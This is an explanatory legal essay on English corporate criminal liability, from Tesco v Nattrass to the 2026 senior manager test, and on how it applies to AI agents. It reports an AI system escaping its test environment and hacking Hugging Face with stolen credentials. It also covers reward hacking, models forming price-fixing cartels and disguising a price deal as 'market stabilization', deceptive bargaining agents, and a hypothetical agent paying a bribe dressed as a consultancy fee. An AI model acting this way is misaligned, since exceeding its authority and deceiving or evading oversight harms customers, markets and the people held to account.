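# The identification doctrine and corporate criminal liability for AI agents

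## How a company can commit a crime, and what changes when software acts for it

Corporate criminal liability is a company's own responsibility for a criminal offence, separate from that of the people who own or run it. Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. A company has no mind, so English courts have traditionally treated the guilty state of mind of a very senior person in the company as the company's own. Lawyers call this rule the identification doctrine. It works only if some human was guilty. Companies now give budgets, email accounts and commercial targets to AI systems that work with little supervision. Such a system can do something that would be a crime if an employee did it, even though every employee is innocent. Whether the company is then guilty of anything depends on rules that Parliament and the courts made with human staff in mind.

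### Acts, fault and the routes to a company

A company is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, and it stays the same person when its shareholders and directors change. Most criminal statutes set out what "a person" must not do, and the Interpretation Act 1978 creates a presumption that "person" includes a company, as the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) explains in *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance it shares with the Serious Fraud Office. The usual punishment is a fine. A court cannot imprison a company, so a company can be guilty only of offences punishable by a fine, which rules out murder.

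Companies are often convicted of crimes. There were more than 5,000 convictions of companies and other non-human legal persons in the year to September 2020, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, the summary of a 2022 options paper by the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales. Many were for breaches of environmental or trading rules, which legislators wrote with companies in mind. Offences like fraud are harder to apply to companies because legislators wrote them for humans.

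An offence of that kind has two parts: a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a fault element (*mens rea*), which is the state of mind that must accompany the act, such as intention, knowledge, recklessness or dishonesty. For example, under section 1 of the Bribery Act 2010, which applies across the UK, a person typically commits bribery by giving someone money or another advantage, intending it to induce someone to do their job improperly. Without that intention, the payment is of a kind that companies make every day.

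Strict liability offences do without some or all of the fault element. Nicola Monaghan, in a textbook chapter on strict, vicarious and corporate liability, calls an offence "strict" if the prosecutor can leave at least one fault element unproved, and "absolute" if it has no fault element at all. In the simplest cases the prosecutor has to prove only the act. An AI system makes the least difference to these offences, because the court does not have to find that anyone had a particular state of mind, though it would still have to decide that the act was the company's.

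Prosecutors have three main ways to convict a company. The first is attribution, which treats a human's act or state of mind as the company's own. At common law it applies only to someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will", but the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now extends it to the crimes of senior managers. The second is vicarious liability, which makes the company answer for what an employee or agent did in the course of the job, without treating that person as the company. English courts use it mainly for strict liability offences, so it is little help in prosecuting fraud or bribery.

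The remaining route is for the company itself to breach a duty. The clearest example is corporate manslaughter, an offence in force since April 2008. The prosecutor must prove a gross breach of a duty of care in how the organisation managed or organised its activity, but no longer has to show that a "controlling mind" was personally responsible, according to the CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter*. Parliament has also made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion and, for large organisations, fraud. These offences require someone associated with the company to have first committed the underlying crime, which has its own fault element. That limits their usefulness for AI, even though the company's own state of mind is irrelevant.

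So outside strict liability and a few special offences such as corporate manslaughter, every route to corporate criminal liability requires a guilty human. Federal courts in the United States apply a wider rule, which attributes the crimes of even junior employees to the company. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on culpability in AI systems, points out that this rule still presupposes "a culpable human agent" whose intent a court can impute to the firm.

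### What an AI agent is, and why nobody can prosecute one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little or no human input at each step. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the goal into smaller tasks, searches for hotels, keeps to the budget and buys the tickets through a web browser. It chooses everything except the goal and perhaps the spending limit, and if it deals with a hotel's own AI agent, possibly no human sees the negotiation.

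The word "agent" causes some confusion because lawyers and engineers use it differently. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, with power to affect the principal's legal position. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company can be an agent. But a company is a legal person and software is not, so software that engineers call an agent is not one in law. This difference is important for statutes that refer to a company's "employees and agents".

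Usually one firm, the developer, builds the model underlying an AI agent, and another, the deployer, puts the agent to use. Other firms may be involved, such as a software company that adapts the model for a particular trade, and each firm controls something different. The deployer can switch the agent off but may know little about how the model was trained, while the developer may know nothing about the agent's task.

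A misaligned agent pursues its task, or some other goal, in ways its developer and user did not want. It can do so without being broken or tampered with. One common form of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a system pursues the goal it was given, but by a method its developers did not intend and may not have foreseen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped its test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Associated Press journalist Eric Tucker reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) that the system did this to get information it needed for a task. If a human employee had done the same, prosecutors would have had an obvious suspect. Some of the legal experts in Tucker's report think a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden,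 given the autonomy of such attacks and the lack of evidence that anyone designed the models to hack into other networks.

The agent cannot be the defendant. Legal systems grant legal personality, and they can grant it to things without minds. The Law Commission mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand that have a form of it. No legal system appears to have granted it to an AI system in a way that would let a prosecutor charge the system. The nearest thing is probably the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that runs partly on automated rules, which the Marshall Islands and the US state of Wyoming allow to become a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that even this recognition goes to the organisation and not to any autonomous system inside it.

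Parliament could change this, and the Law Commission discusses the idea as a possible, "perhaps radical", reform, but it would raise practical problems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes by AI agents, rejects criminal responsibility for the agents themselves, partly because it is difficult to give an artificial entity a traceable identity and to assign intent to it. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and it is hard to say which one the court would be trying. An agent also has no money of its own to pay a fine.

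*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) presents a hypothetical in which a founder staffs a start-up with AI agents, and one of them writes glowing forecasts for investors. This raises the question of whether that agent has engaged in fraudulent misrepresentation. The investors have read the same forecasts however the law classifies the agent.

### The liability gap

In July 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, the Law Commission used the term "liability gap" for a case in which no natural or legal person is liable for the harm that an AI system causes, or for its other conduct. The Commission says autonomy makes such gaps possible but not inevitable. It expects them mainly with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, since other systems are easier to predict and control.

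The Law Commission also cautioned that a gap in liability is not automatically a defect. Humans and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, and only certain conduct is criminal. Its test is whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability. This seems right. Anyone who wants a new offence therefore needs to show not only that an AI agent did something bad and no one went to court, but also what punishment would have achieved and why other parts of the law would not be enough.

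The gap may be small in private law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the question in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Its central conclusion, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the final version of July 2026, is that English law can generally deal with harms from AI without a wholly new regime. But the statement covers only non-deliberate harms, which is a large part of why it could reach that conclusion. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but not that anyone intended the harm. The Law Commission notes that even a very small risk can be foreseeable in this sense. A prosecutor who charges bribery has to prove somebody's intent, so the Taskforce's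 conclusion does not carry over to the criminal law.

When a company escapes liability, a junior worker can also be left exposed to blame. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a fatal accident in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the human safety driver. This was not strictly a liability gap, because someone was charged, but it may not have been the right person. The paper raises the concern that blame falls on the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had. The Uber driver was at least in the car and had the job of watching the road, whereas many AI agents have nobody in an equivalent role.

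### A running case

Suppose a firm with 400 staff deploys an AI agent to win supply contracts. The firm gives the agent a budget and lets it write to customers and make payments. The agent pays a "consultancy fee" to an employee of a potential customer, who then awards the firm the contract. Nobody ordered or approved the payment. Afterwards, the firm's engineers find in the agent's logs a prediction that the payment would secure the award.

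The customer's employee may well be guilty of taking a bribe, but that does not help a case against the firm, because the employee works for someone else. The money came from the firm's account and the firm keeps the contract, but no human on the paying side intended the payment to secure the contract. The only trace of anything like an intention is in the logs of the software, which cannot commit a crime. Even treating the firm as the payer means assuming that a payment made by the software counts as the firm's. The Law Commission makes a similar assumption in its example of a system that lies to a company's investors.

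The case is invented, but it is not far from real events. In June 2025 Anthropic described in *Project Vend* how its model Claude had run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude's instructions began by telling it that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to generate profits. A year later, AI was running whole stores and cafes, as Nick Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among AI bargaining agents in simulated negotiations, and warned that the same could happen in real use when firms train agents to maximise financial returns.

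Logs like the ones in the running case are quite realistic. The closest evidence comes from Andon Labs, the evaluation company that worked with Anthropic on the shop. It also built *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a simulated year. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a set of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one vending run, the model wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the run it considered proposing a price agreement anyway because it could pass as "market stabilization".

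There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The numbers are small, and the model often seemed to detect that no real customers were involved. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, and none of these reports describes an agent paying a bribe. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily a behaviour can be detected than on how much harm it does. If that is correct, a bribe disguised as a consultancy fee is close to the kind of thing an agent might do, though the company warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

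Small changes to the facts make a large difference to the law, and three of them will matter:

- A manager suspected. Say that a sales manager saw the fee in a weekly report, noticed that the payee worked for the customer, and decided not to ask.
- A manager approved. The agent put the payment forward for sign-off and the manager agreed to it, knowing what it was for. There is now a guilty human, and what remains to settle is whether that person is senior enough for the guilt to count as the firm's.
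- The agent runs a whole division. It sets prices, chooses suppliers and decides which contracts to pursue, with the authority that a divisional director would normally have. Nobody below board level has a comparable role, and the board sees only quarterly totals.

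## The identification doctrine and the directing mind

The identification doctrine began in a civil case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum Co* (1915). A cargo of benzine had burned because a ship's boilers were defective, and the cargo's owners sued the company that owned the ship. Under the Merchant Shipping Act 1894, a shipowner could escape liability for a loss that happened without the owner's "actual fault or privity" (roughly, if the owner was not to blame and did not know). A company, unlike a human shipowner, cannot itself know about defective boilers. But Mr Lennard, who managed the ship for the company, knew about them and failed to act, as Ma and Ryder recount in *Progress or stagnation?* (2025), a history of corporate criminal liability in the UK. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Lennard's fault was the company's own.

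Viscount Haldane said that a company is an "abstraction", so a court must look for its will in some person who is "really the directing mind and will of the corporation". The fault of an ordinary employee would not have been enough. Haldane was interpreting one section of one statute, but lawyers came to treat his words as a general rule about companies.

### How the rule entered criminal law

At one time lawyers doubted that a company could commit a crime like conspiracy at all, since it had no mind with which to conspire. Three cases in 1944 ended that doubt:

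- *DPP v Kent and Sussex Contractors*. A company had used false documents to obtain wartime fuel rations, and the question was whether a company could intend to deceive. The court held that it could, through the officer responsible. Lord Reid later described this officer as the transport manager, though Ma and Ryder's account has the managing director.
- *R v ICR Haulage*. The court held that a company could be guilty of conspiracy to defraud, because the managing director's act was the company's act. It added that in other cases the answer would depend on the charge, the position of the officer or agent, and the circumstances, which left the rule very open.
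- *Moore v Bresler*. The company secretary, who was also the general manager, and a branch sales manager submitted tax returns that understated the company's sales. The court treated their intent to deceive as the company's. Critics called this an "undue extension" of corporate liability because of how junior the sales manager was. Ma and Ryder also give the reply of one commentator, Yarosky, that the secretary's office brought him close enough to the top for the result to stand.

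None of these cases set a clear test of seniority, and neither did *Bolton v Graham*, another civil case, decided in 1956, about whether a landlord company intended to occupy its own premises. The directors met only once a year and left the business to managers, and the Court of Appeal treated the managers' intention as the company's. So the intention of people below the board could count, at least if the board had really left the business to them. Lord Justice Denning compared a company to a human body, in which the directors and managers are the brain and some other people are "nothing more than hands to do the work". Some lawyers tried to stretch his words to cover everyone in a company whose job involved brain work.

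### Tesco and the packet of washing powder

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), usually cited by its 1972 law report. In September 1969 a window poster at a Tesco store in Northwich offered Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d., a shilling off the normal price. One evening an assistant, Miss Rogers, found the special packs gone and filled the shelf with ordinary ones. She did not tell the store manager, Mr Clement, who wrote "All special offers O.K." in the store's record book the next morning without checking the shelf. A pensioner who came in for the cheap powder had to pay full price and complained to an inspector. The magistrates fined Tesco £25.

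The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made it an offence to indicate that goods were cheaper than they really were. The prosecutor did not have to prove that anyone intended to mislead. But section 24(1) gave the defendant a defence with two parts, and Tesco had to prove both:

- (a) The offence was due to a mistake, to reliance on information supplied to the defendant, to "the act or default of another person", or to an accident or "some other cause beyond his control".
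- (b) The defendant took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid such an offence "by himself or any person under his control".

The magistrates accepted that Tesco had been diligent, but held that Clement represented the company when he supervised staff, so he was not "another person". The Divisional Court held that he was another person, but that Tesco had delegated its duty of diligence to him, so his carelessness counted as Tesco's. The House of Lords held that Clement was another person and that Tesco had been diligent, and it quashed the conviction.

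To do this the judges had to decide whose acts counted as Tesco's. Part (b) is about what "he", the defendant, did, and a company acts only through people. Lord Reid said that a directing mind acts *as* the company, not *for* it. The directing mind is normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. Their subordinates carry out orders, even when they have some discretion. But the board can delegate part of its work to someone with "full discretion to act independently of instructions from them", and within that area that person also acts as the company.

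Clement had nothing like this. He worked under a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and then the board. Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine which was devised".

The five judges used slightly different tests for who counts as a company's directing mind, as the Law Commission pointed out in 2022. Viscount Dilhorne asked who actually controlled the business, or part of it, without being under anyone else's orders. Lord Diplock looked to the company's constitution and the people it formally entrusted with the company's powers. Both tests give the same result for a store manager, but they could easily give different results for someone who runs a division in practice without a formal appointment.

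### Delegation as a shield

The effect of delegation depends on how much control the board gives up. If the board gives a manager complete control of something, the law treats the manager as the company for that purpose, and the manager's guilt is the company's guilt. If the board gives the manager a job but keeps the power to give orders, the manager is still another person, and the company can use the manager's failure as part of its own defence. Partial delegation protected Tesco because its several hundred store managers each had enough responsibility to be at fault, but not enough power for their fault to count as the company's.

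The company still had to prove it had been diligent. Lord Reid said magistrates should not accept "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it". Viscount Dilhorne added that it is not enough to appoint a competent person and then never check on them. Tesco had sent Clement on a six-day management course and a half-day course about the Act, and an inspector responsible for only six to eight stores visited every week. But the record book was unreliable, because Clement had filled in the "O.K." entries for earlier days that week only after the inspector of weights and measures came about the complaint. The magistrates knew this and still thought the system was good enough.

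Some MPs disliked the result. Less than six weeks after the judgment, Mr Fletcher-Cooke complained in Parliament that nobody had expected the Act to let a large business escape by blaming one of its managers (Hansard, 1971). The minister, Mr Ridley, refused to change the law and suggested that prosecutors should pursue the guilty person, not "anyone handy". Another MP, J. T. Price, replied that if the government applied this approach to factory safety, prosecutors would pursue the worker on the spot and the main culprits might get away.

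If the supermarket had used an AI agent to manage its prices and posters, and the agent had made Clement's mistake, the agent could not have been "another person", because software is not a person in law. This reading fits section 23, which made the other person guilty of the offence, and section 24(2), which required the defendant to help the prosecutor identify that person before the hearing. Lord Reid relied on the fact that Clement was liable to prosecution, which an AI agent is not.

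The supermarket might then argue that the agent was "some other cause beyond his control". Lord Diplock's speech gives this some support, since he thought the listed causes all involved an offence that happened without the defendant's knowledge or acquiescence. An error that surprised everyone would meet that description. But the words "beyond his control" are a serious obstacle, because the firm chose the agent, connected it to the tills and can switch it off. A failure at the data centre that hosts the model looks like a cause beyond the firm's control, but an agent doing its assigned job badly usually does not.

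The supermarket would do better to blame a human or a company. It could blame the model's developer, which is a legal person and may have been at fault, or the employee whose job was to check the agent's work. Viscount Dilhorne said that the person blamed need not have done the prohibited act, as long as the act resulted from that person's default, and Clement's own default was a failure to supervise. So a firm with a pricing agent and one junior reviewer could blame the reviewer as Tesco blamed Clement. If the reviewer had thousands of prices to check each day, a court should doubt that the firm was diligent. Still, the defence gives firms a reason to appoint a human reviewer even if the reviewer can do little, which raises the same worry as the Uber case about blaming the nearest person.

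Fraud and bribery have no due diligence defence of this kind, but the Lords' account of who counts as the company came to apply to those offences too.

### Meridian and the purpose of the statute

The Court of Appeal applied that account within months. In *R v Andrews-Weatherfoil* (1972) the prosecution alleged that a managing director, a "technical" director and the manager of a housing division had taken part in corruption in which the inducement was an offer of employment. The trial judge's directions implied that the company could be convicted if any one of them was guilty. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that not every manager has the "status and authority" to make their acts the company's acts, and that the jury had to consider whether each of the three did.

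*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995) seemed to loosen the rule. Two senior employees of an investment company, neither of them on the board, secretly bought a large stake in another company in their employer's name. New Zealand law required an investor to give notice once it knew it held a stake of that size. The employees gave no notice, and the company argued that it did not know about the stake because its board did not. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand, rejected this argument.

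In outline, Lord Hoffmann's method was for a court to begin with a company's "primary" rules, under which the acts of the board or of the shareholders as a whole are the company's acts, and then add the ordinary rules of agency and vicarious liability. Sometimes these rules will not work, because the law in question requires an act or state of mind of the defendant "himself". If Parliament nevertheless meant that law to apply to companies, and the primary rules would defeat its intention, the court must make a special rule of attribution by interpreting the statute to decide whose act or knowledge Parliament meant to count. In *Meridian* it was the knowledge of the people with "authority to do the deal". If only the board's knowledge had counted, a company could have avoided the duty by not telling its board.

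This approach is attractive and has worked for narrow offences. In *Tesco v Brent* (1993), a shop had sold an age-restricted video to a child, and the High Court held that the relevant knowledge was that of the employee who made the sale. The Law Commission noted that Tesco's board would never be at the till. But it is not obvious whose knowledge should count for fraud, since one can commit it in a boardroom or over the telephone. The Law Commission also doubted that courts should work out a separate rule for each of thousands of offences, because it might take years of appeals to settle the rules.

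### Barclays and the committee

The criminal courts have mostly kept to *Tesco*, and Davis (2018) read it narrowly in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor*. During the 2008 financial crisis, Barclays urgently needed capital to avoid a government bailout, and it raised some from investors in Qatar. The bank stated publicly that it was paying them a 1.5% commission. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that they had insisted on 3.25%, and that Barclays paid the difference through a sham £42 million agreement for "advisory services". A second agreement, for £280 million, accompanied another round of fundraising that autumn. The SFO charged the bank with conspiracy to commit fraud, relying on the alleged knowledge of its chief executive, finance director and other senior people. It also charged the bank with unlawful financial assistance over a $3 billion loan to Qatar.

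A Crown Court judge, Mr Justice Jay, dismissed the charges against the bank, and the SFO asked the High Court to let it bring them again. Both courts had to assume that the prosecution's allegations were true, though they may well have been false, as all four individuals who later stood trial were acquitted. Lord Justice Davis held that Barclays would not be guilty even if its chief executive and finance director were.

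The reason was that, under the board's resolutions, the executives could not complete the deal on their own. For the first fundraising, the board had approved a 1.5% commission and given the Board Finance Committee full authority to approve the transaction. The executives had a lot of freedom to negotiate, but Davis held that they needed "entire autonomy to do the deal in question". The committee's approval was not a formality, and on the prosecution's own case the executives had deceived it. The chief executive was a member of the committee, but what he kept from the other members did not count as the committee's knowledge.

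Davis also pointed out that, on the SFO's argument, the bank would have been guilty of conspiracy even if the committee had become suspicious and stopped both deals. This seems strange, because part of a board's job is to catch a chief executive who is planning a fraud.

The problem is that the same test can clear a company whose board supervises badly. In *Tesco*, as the Law Commission observed, "full discretion" allowed people outside the usual senior group to count as the company, but in *Barclays* even a chief executive had to have it. The Law Commission compared three companies. In the first, the directors commit fraud together, and the company is guilty. In the second, they leave everything to a chief executive who commits fraud, and the company is also guilty. In the third, the board exercises some oversight but does it badly, and the chief executive commits the same fraud. That company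 is not guilty, because the chief executive lacks the authority to make it guilty and the board lacks the knowledge.

*Meridian* did not help the SFO. Davis distinguished it because the employees there actually had authority to make the investment. The courts also would not make a special rule for the Fraud Act 2006. Jay had said that a statute's purpose is not "thwarted" just because prosecution becomes harder. On this view, a court can depart from the identification doctrine only if the doctrine would make an offence unworkable against companies, which it almost never does because small companies can still be convicted.

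### The moral argument, and the small shopkeeper

The judges' narrowness has a moral basis. Put together from the speeches in *Tesco* and from Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the argument goes something like this:

1. To convict someone of fraud or bribery is to blame them, so courts should convict only those who are personally at fault. In Lord Morris's words, "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others."
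2. An employee's guilty mind is the employee's own. Employing someone does not make their intentions yours.
3. A company that faces a charge of fraud is entitled to the same protection as a human.
4. A company has no mind, so it can be personally at fault only through people who *are* the company, as opposed to people who work for it.
5. Those people are the ones with supreme authority, who answer to nobody else inside the company.
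6. So a company is guilty only if one of those people is guilty.

Horder calls this a moral argument "by proxy": directors are moral agents, and the company borrows the protections that they would have.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to reject, but premise 3 is more doubtful. US federal courts do not accept it, and hold companies liable for the crimes of junior staff under a rule called *respondeat superior*. When Davis asked why the SFO was prosecuting Barclays at all, he noted that innocent shareholders would in practice bear any fine. That is equally true when the whole board is guilty. The identification doctrine therefore makes it rarer for people to pay for the misdeeds of others, but doesn't prevent it.

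As for premise 4, a director can bind a company to a contract, but as Horder says, this makes the director the company's agent and does not show that the inanimate company did anything. Horder suspects that identification is really vicarious liability within very tight limits, meant to ensure that the label "guilty of fraud" is fair. If so, premise 5 has to justify those limits. Horder's best reason for premise 5 is that directors have a special status under company law, and that a director who commits a crime is not betraying any higher authority in the company. But the executives in *Barclays* were directors, and on the SFO's case they did betray the board. Dsouza (2020), in *The Corporate Agent in Criminal Law*, would drop premise 5 and treat every officer and employee as the company while they act within their real or apparent authority.

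The objection that has done most damage is about size. In a corner shop the owner orders the stock, writes the poster and serves the customer, so whatever the owner knows, the business knows. In a chain of several hundred shops the same knowledge sits four levels below the board. The same conduct can therefore convict the small firm and not the large one. There is a further effect on incentives, which the Law Commission thought a legitimate criticism: a board that looks closely at the business risks acquiring guilty knowledge, and a board that does not is safer. (A director who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids confirming it is another matter, since the law generally treats this as knowledge.)

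Lord Reid denied any discrimination, saying that the small shopkeeper's "opposite number" was Mr Clement, who could also be prosecuted. This comparison ignores the two businesses. The shopkeeper pays the fine out of the shop's profits, whereas Clement pays his own fine and Tesco keeps the extra shilling. Davis made the better argument that large companies have to delegate and that it would be wrong to assume they do so to avoid liability. The Law Commission accepted this but thought it fair to ask how the criminal law should treat the consequences of delegation, whatever the motive.

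The size objection does not refute premises 1 and 2, since a large company's board may well be blameless. But it is a strong objection to premise 5. Authority at the top mostly reflects how many layers of management a company has, so it is a poor guide to how much blame the company deserves.

### The supply contract

In the running case, no human at the firm intended or knew about the agent's payment to the customer's employee, so the firm is not guilty of bribery under the identification doctrine.

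The agent cannot be the firm's directing mind. The Law Commission defines a directing mind as a natural person, meaning "a living human being", and Lord Reid assumed that a company acts through living people. Even if a court ignored this, the agent would lack the necessary authority. It works within a budget, and the firm can overrule it or switch it off, so it falls well short of "entire autonomy". Although the agent did all the planning, it corresponds to the hands in Denning's comparison of a company to a human body.

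A special rule of attribution in the style of *Meridian* also looks unlikely. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 creates a separate offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery. Because Parliament provided this other way to reach companies whose directors knew nothing of the bribery, a court would find it hard to conclude that the identification doctrine defeats the Act's purpose.

The result is stranger when the agent runs a whole division and the board sees only quarterly totals. A human with that much freedom might well satisfy Lord Reid's test of full discretion, or Viscount Dilhorne's test of actual control, and the human's guilt would then be the firm's. A board that hands the division to software gives up just as much control, but the software has no guilt that could be attributed to the firm. Only the directors' guilt could count, and they no longer know about the decisions the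 agent has taken over. Total delegation to software therefore shields the firm completely under the doctrine, even though the same delegation to a human would put it at risk.

AI agents could also give the heads of small firms some of the distance from wrongdoing that used to require several layers of management. Without an agent, the founder of a five-person firm would probably have to make a corrupt payment personally, and the law would treat the founder's act and intent as the company's. If the same agent makes the payment, the founder can be as ignorant of it as the board of a bank. Some difference between large and small firms remains, because a founder who works next to the agent is more likely to see what it is doing.

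Finding a guilty human does not always help the prosecutor convict the firm. If the sales manager approved the payment knowing what it was for, the manager may be guilty of bribery. But a sales manager takes orders from directors, as the housing manager in *Andrews-Weatherfoil* presumably did, so at common law the firm would very probably still be innocent. Parliament set out to change that result with the senior manager test, now in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

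## The senior manager test

Parliament changed the rule in two steps. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force from 26 December 2023, made a company guilty of a listed economic crime, such as bribery, fraud or false accounting, if a "senior manager" committed it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026 and applies the same test to every offence in UK law. Section 196 still governs conduct between those two dates.

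The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) give the government's reasons. Companies have grown larger and more complex since *Tesco*, so their directing mind is harder to identify. An employee who controls a large area of the business may have enough authority to do serious harm, but not enough for their guilt to count as the company's. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that the reform was meant to reduce the unfairness between small and large companies, and that the Home Office expected it to deter crime without necessarily producing "an increase in new cases".

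The identification doctrine still exists alongside the new test, but prosecutors have little reason to use it for new offences. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), section 250 passed through Parliament quietly and without amendment.

### Who is a senior manager?

The Act defines a senior manager as "an individual who plays a significant role" either in deciding how the organisation should run all or a substantial part of its activities, or in actually "managing or organising" them. The organisation can be a company or a partnership of any size, including a foreign one.

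Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their role, "irrespective of their title, remuneration, qualifications or employment status", as the Home Office puts it. A chief financial officer would normally count, whether or not they sit on the board, and so would someone with a significant role in human resources. Some people outside the chain of command would also count, such as those in strategic compliance roles. Dechert's *Beyond the Directing Mind* (2026) suggests that the manager need not be in the UK, and gives the example of a chief data officer in Singapore who sets policy for a group of companies.

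Whether activities are a "substantial part" of a company's activities depends on how important they are to the business as a whole. The Law Commission thought that the manager of a single store would not usually qualify as a senior manager, so the store manager in *Tesco* would probably still be too junior. The executives in *Barclays* would clearly be senior enough. Horder thinks that even the housing manager in *Andrews-Weatherfoil* would now probably qualify, which would reverse the result of that case.

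### Authority, and some missing limits

The senior manager must commit the offence while acting within "the actual or apparent scope of their authority". According to the Home Office, the act only has to be of a type that the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. Nobody needs to have authorised the crime itself. A chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances is acting within their authority, because making statements about the finances is part of the job.

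"Apparent authority" comes from the law of agency. Suppose a board appoints a managing director but forbids them to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval. Their actual authority stops at £500. But a supplier who does not know about the limit can assume the director has the usual powers of a managing director, and can hold the company to a larger order.

That makes sense in contract law, because the supplier relied on appearances. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, a critique of the clause that became section 250, argues that an outsider's expectations have no obvious bearing on whether a company committed a crime. It also objects that a "type" of act is hard to define. If a doctor who manages a private clinic sexually assaults patients while pretending to examine them, the assault could be classed as a kind of examination or as a different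 act done under cover of one. The same problem can arise with bribery, where one bank transfer may be described either as "paying a consultant", which many managers may do, or as "paying off a customer's employee", which they may not. The Home Office's example favours the broader description, and courts will probably follow it for ordinary business crimes.

The Law Commission had wanted to leave authority out of the test, according to a July 2026 briefing by the barristers' chambers Red Lion Chambers. The Commission suggested that it should be enough for the senior manager to have engaged in, authorised or permitted the conduct.

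Section 250 has one express exception, for conduct abroad. The organisation is not guilty if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the organisation would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. For example, a British manager of a French company who pays a bribe in France may be guilty under UK law because of their nationality, but this does not make the French company guilty. The exception protects British companies much less, because some UK offences, including bribery, also apply to what they do abroad.

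Other limits that one might expect are missing:

- The manager need not have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a manager who steals from the company by fraud could make it guilty of the fraud of which it is the victim. US federal law, which is in other ways harsher on companies, does require an intention to benefit the company.
- The company has no defence of having had good procedures to prevent the crime. The offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud do have one, but prosecutors may be able to get round it by charging the company with the bribery or fraud itself, as Baker McKenzie note.
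- The offence need not be a business crime, or even one that requires intention. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* gives the example of a senior manager who speeds down the motorway to close a deal by one o'clock, and so makes the company guilty of speeding.

### Horder's criticism

Horder was writing about section 196, but the criticism applies equally to section 250, which has the same definition. It has two parts.

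The first is that the test is in substance a form of vicarious liability. The people whose guilt counts under the identification doctrine answer to nobody else inside the company, whereas a senior manager below the board does. Horder imagines a board that has just reminded all its managers of its long-standing zero-tolerance policy on corruption. One of them then pays a bribe to win business. Under the senior manager test, the company is guilty of bribery, just as if the board had ordered it, even though the board had sincerely tried to stop it. Horder thinks it would be fairer to say that the company *failed to prevent* bribery, and to acquit it if it had taken reasonable steps.

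This seems to describe the test correctly, but it is less clear that the test is therefore worse than the old one. Horder suspects the same of the identification doctrine, so the disagreement is about where to draw the line, and the government can fairly reply that the old line let large companies off too easily. The lack of a procedures defence is harder to justify. A company with an honest board and excellent controls can only hope that prosecutors will decline to charge it or that a court will reduce the fine.

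It is also unclear who counts as a senior manager. The Law Commission said that if a company publishes two newspapers, the senior management of each would count, since each paper is a substantial part of the business. Horder asks what happens if the company owns a string of local papers, each with an editor who does essentially the same job. The definition also seems to cover people who mostly follow rules set by others, such as someone who manages a company's IT. Canadian courts, applying a similar test, seem in practice to have limited it to people responsible for strategic policy. British courts might do the same, though the words "managing or organising" in the British definition make that harder.

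Most respondents to the Law Commission's consultation saw no merit in the Canadian and Australian versions of the rule, and Horder notes that the CPS and the SFO were among them. By July 2026 the SFO had changed its view. Victoria Fitzpatrick of the SFO told the Red Lion Chambers meeting that the office strongly supported a statutory rule because it focuses on people with genuine operational control.

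### Enforcement so far

In June 2026, Baker McKenzie reported that there had been no prosecutions under section 196, two and a half years after it came into force. The test was still untried in court in August, according to the law firm Willkie. Section 250 applies only to conduct on or after 29 June 2026, so cases under it may be years away. Pinsent Masons' *UK businesses face higher risks under extension to corporate criminal liability rules* (2026) notes that enforcement of the Bribery Act took around five years to get under way, except where companies reported themselves.

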